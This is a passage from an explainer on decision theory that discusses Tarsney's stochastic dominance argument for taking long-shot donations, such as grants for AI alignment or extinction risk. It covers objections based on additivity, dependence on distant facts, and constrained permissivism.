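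### The total and the difference

*Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance*, an online explainer, notes that Tarsney's argument assumes people want to maximize the total good in the world rather than the good they do themselves. The safe option guarantees that the donor saves a life, even though it doesn't guarantee a good total. Someone who cares about the good they do themselves can ignore how good the rest of the world is, since it is the same whichever option they choose.

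This is the most important objection for donors, because the original complaint about Shivani's donation was that it would almost certainly make no difference. It is less convincing as a view about helping others. In the example, a donor who insists on the safe option accepts a lower chance of reaching any given total of people saved, to be sure of having personally saved someone. People who need help have no obvious reason to care which donor provides it.

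The argument also assumes that value is additive, so that a saved life adds the same amount whatever else exists. On theories on which equality or average welfare matters, the value a life adds depends on who else is alive and how well off they are, so the donor can't treat the value of the rest of the world as a separate amount to add.

In Tarsney's simple model, the long shot either leads to a wonderful future or has no effect. But if humanity survives, its future could be astronomically bad. A grant that prevents extinction might therefore also raise the chance that the world's total value is far lower than uncertainty about the rest of the world makes likely. Saving one life for certain could give better odds of avoiding such a low total, in which case neither option would dominate the other. An alignment grant might escape this problem if it also made terrible futures less likely.

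### Beings in distant galaxies

Tarsney acknowledges that the argument makes choices depend on apparently irrelevant facts. Whether someone must take a risk in a life-or-death situation can depend on how unsure they are about beings in distant galaxies they can never affect. If astronomers and historians worked out exactly how much good the rest of the universe contains, a donor could prefer the safe option again.

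One reader of the online summary objected that this undermines a main attraction of utilitarianism, which is that choices should depend only on the people they affect. Another replied that utilitarians already have to consider whether a butterfly's wings might change the results of a donation, so considering a distant butterfly they can't affect is not much stranger. But the first butterfly matters because, unlike the distant one, it could change what the donation does.

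Wilkinson showed that nobody can ignore small probabilities while keeping both stochastic dominance and separability, even if separability covers only independent events. Someone who wants to keep stochastic dominance and ignore small probabilities therefore has to let distant facts matter, and can then refuse some long shots.

### A permissive conclusion

*Exceeding Expectations* proposes that an option is permissible whenever no other option stochastically dominates it. A reader of the summary thought this rule allowed too much. Without background uncertainty, it would permit choosing a 50% chance of losing 10²⁰ units of value over a certain loss of 10, because the gamble has a 50% chance of losing nothing.

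In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney defends *constrained permissivism*, which adds requirements on how a person's plans fit together. Under this view, people may put an upper limit on value or leave some preferences about long shots unsettled, but they must not be fully fanatical. Suppose someone has a ticket for the St. Petersburg game and, after learning their prize, can exchange it for a ticket to a new game with slightly smaller prizes. Someone who always maximizes expected value would exchange any prize, because the new ticket has an infinite expected value. Their plan therefore amounts to swapping the original ticket for a worse one. Tarsney also rules out the opposite extreme, quantile discounting, because it leads to circular preferences.

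This leaves people free to refuse extreme demands. For example, anyone might unknowingly carry a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, someone who maximizes expected value might have to wear full protective equipment to work every day. Tarsney thinks this would probably reduce the risk too little for stochastic dominance to require it, so people may go to work as usual.

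### Whether the unit still matters

For gifts above the limit, this argument removes most of the problem of units. Suppose a foundation splits a $100 million programme into 10,000 equal grants. With constant returns, each grant has a ten-thousandth of the programme's effect on risk and would save a ten-thousandth as many lives if spent on vitamin A. The ratio stays the same, so the programme and its grants either all pass the test or all fail it. Even the alignment field's $1.85 billion for 2026 would save only about half a million lives if spent on vitamin A, a tiny number compared with a background of 10¹⁴.

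If returns are not constant, perhaps because the grants share a doubtful premise, the funder has to consider what the next grant adds. A strong field doesn't justify a weak grant like Goofus, because adding Goofus to the field doesn't dominate adding $100,000 of vitamin A supplements.

The supplements also don't dominate Goofus if the future is large enough to give him the higher expected value. Below the limit, stochastic dominance leaves the choice open, so someone who wants to ignore small probabilities there still has to decide whether to apply a threshold to one grant, an agenda or the whole field. The same is true of donors who care only about the difference they make, even for grants well above the limit.
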